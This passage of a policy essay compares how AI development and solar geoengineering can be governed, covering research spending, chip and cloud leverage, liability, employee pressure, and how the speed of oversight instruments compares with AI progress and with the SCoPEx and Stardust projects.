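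Not all of that is for research, because OpenAI has other costs, such as running its models for customers and paying sales staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went on research and development. The proportion may well have changed since. But even if only a tenth of OpenAI's costs in 2026 were for research, Stardust's entire funding would cover just over three days of that research.

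Spending on data centres is an even poorer measure of research. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that total up to $740 billion for 2026. Those companies also use their data centres to run other firms' software, store photographs and answer customers' questions, and some of Amazon's investment goes on warehouses. The total roughly indicates how much computing power could be available for research, but research budgets are much smaller.

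### What governments and others can still withhold

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to a grant, because a company cannot train a frontier model without them and only a few firms can make them. The United States has used its control over chips mainly against foreign rivals. Chip controls also cannot separate dangerous experiments from harmless ones, because a developer can use the same chips for both. A cloud provider could cut off a particular customer within hours, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in the developers that rent their machines, so doing this would go against their own interests.

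The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model in the EU. This matters to a company that wants European customers, but much less to one that keeps its best model for internal research.

**Liability and insurance.** Lawsuits can cost companies much more than fines from the American state regulators. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). That is 1,500 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. But authors sued in August 2024, and the settlement didn't get final approval until July 2026. Insurers could act sooner by demanding safeguards before they sell a policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several had instead asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from certain policies. Companies would feel more pressure if the law or their customers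 required them to be insured.

Governments have much more power as customers in geoengineering than in AI. Reflective's workshop concluded that there probably would not be a market for sunlight reflection unless governments created one, whereas AI companies have more than a billion other users. Governments may also use their purchasing power to weaken a company's restrictions on how its AI is used. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

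**Employees.** Skilled staff are hard to replace and can act within days. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in less than a week. No other form of pressure on a frontier company has worked so quickly. But the employees used this pressure to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee the company, and many of them had a financial stake in the company's success.

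### Five years and twenty-two months

SCoPEx spent about five years under review without a flight, from 2019 until March 2024, according to the dates committee members give in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*.

AI models improved greatly in much less time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a difficult test of reasoning across many academic subjects, on which the best model scored 8%. Twenty-two months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable, though Fable could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. A review as long as SCoPEx's that began when the exam came out would end around the start of 2030.

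This comparison makes geoengineering look slower than it has to be. SCoPEx stalled because people objected to it, but a commercial team, Stardust, moved faster and published a particle design 38 months after its founding. Manufacturing will take longer. According to the abstract of *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* in Geoengineering News (2026), the company expects to need about seven years to reach a million tonnes of particles a year, and reflecting 1% of sunlight would take ten million. At the company's estimated price of about $5 per kilogram, ten million tonnes would cost $50 billion a year, excluding the cost of aircraft.

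AI research is also harder to delay. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to set research back by only two to three days, or about 6% of that time. During the delay, staff can keep testing new methods on smaller models, then use what they have learned in the large run. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 support this, since they suggest that most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of the models it released.

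SCoPEx had no comparable way to make up lost time. Delaying its balloon flight by a year would have delayed the measurements by a year, because no other team was about to make them.

The estimate depends on a model of how AI research works and could be far off. It also measures only the delay to capabilities. Anthropic's security and alignment staff still get six more weeks before the run begins, which may be useful even if the delay barely slows the company down.

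### Which rules can keep up

| Instrument | Time it takes | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx's advisory committee | About five years | Yes |
| The copyright case against Anthropic | Nearly two years | No |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days at first | Only research on more capable models |
| EU notification of a large model | Within two weeks | No |
| New York's incident reports | 72 hours | No |
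| A run on AISI's hardest cyber range | About five hours at the quickest | Only if the company chooses |

A slow review can govern a fast-moving technology if the work has to wait for it. Drug companies can invent molecules quickly but must finish clinical trials before selling them. SCoPEx's reviewers took years without losing control of the experiment because Harvard had agreed not to fly during the review. AI companies usually keep working while others deliberate, so delay favours them.

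Regulators could set conditions for permission in advance, for example with a compute threshold. Evaluators who already have desks and access inside a company can begin testing immediately, whereas SCoPEx's committee first had to work out its own procedure. Automatic monitoring can be faster still, although OpenAI's detected the Hugging Face break-in late.

Deciding on the conditions will still take time, particularly if the public is to have a say. Governments can do that work between models, then apply the conditions to each new one. They would need to revise the conditions often, since a test that is difficult in April may be useless by December. A rule that blocks the next step until somebody has updated the test would give companies a reason to help update it quickly.

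### Are the two fields becoming more alike?

Stardust is funded by venture capital, keeps its research confidential, has lobbyists in Washington and wrote its own code of conduct. It says it is building an option for governments and wants regulation. In all these respects it resembles an AI company. Stardust's $75 million is roughly as much as ARIA's whole £56.8 million programme, so private money is no longer a minor part of geoengineering funding.

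People disagree about how this happened. Legal Planet argues that opponents of research deprived public programmes of funding, though these were the easiest to hold to account, and that private money then took their place. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, who support a non-use agreement, ask in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of geoengineering are surprised that companies have arrived. Both sides can cite Stardust's history. Its founders found the idea in the US National Academies' 2021 report, which had recommended public research, and later raised more money than most public programmes have had.

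The companies resemble each other mostly in how they behave. OpenAI can build a model and sell it to millions of people without needing a government to buy anything. Stardust has no such customers, and it would need factories, aircraft and at least one willing state before it could cool the planet. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist quoted by Rivero, says no Silicon Valley venture capitalist could carry out such a programme and even a billionaire would eventually run out of money.

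The field has not settled how large a role companies should have. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October and were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

A government contract would make Stardust much more like an AI company, because it would have revenue, a reason to expand and a powerful customer with a stake in its success. Governments would be in a strong position just before signing the first contract, and could require open data, independent tests and shared patents, as a research council attaches conditions to a grant.
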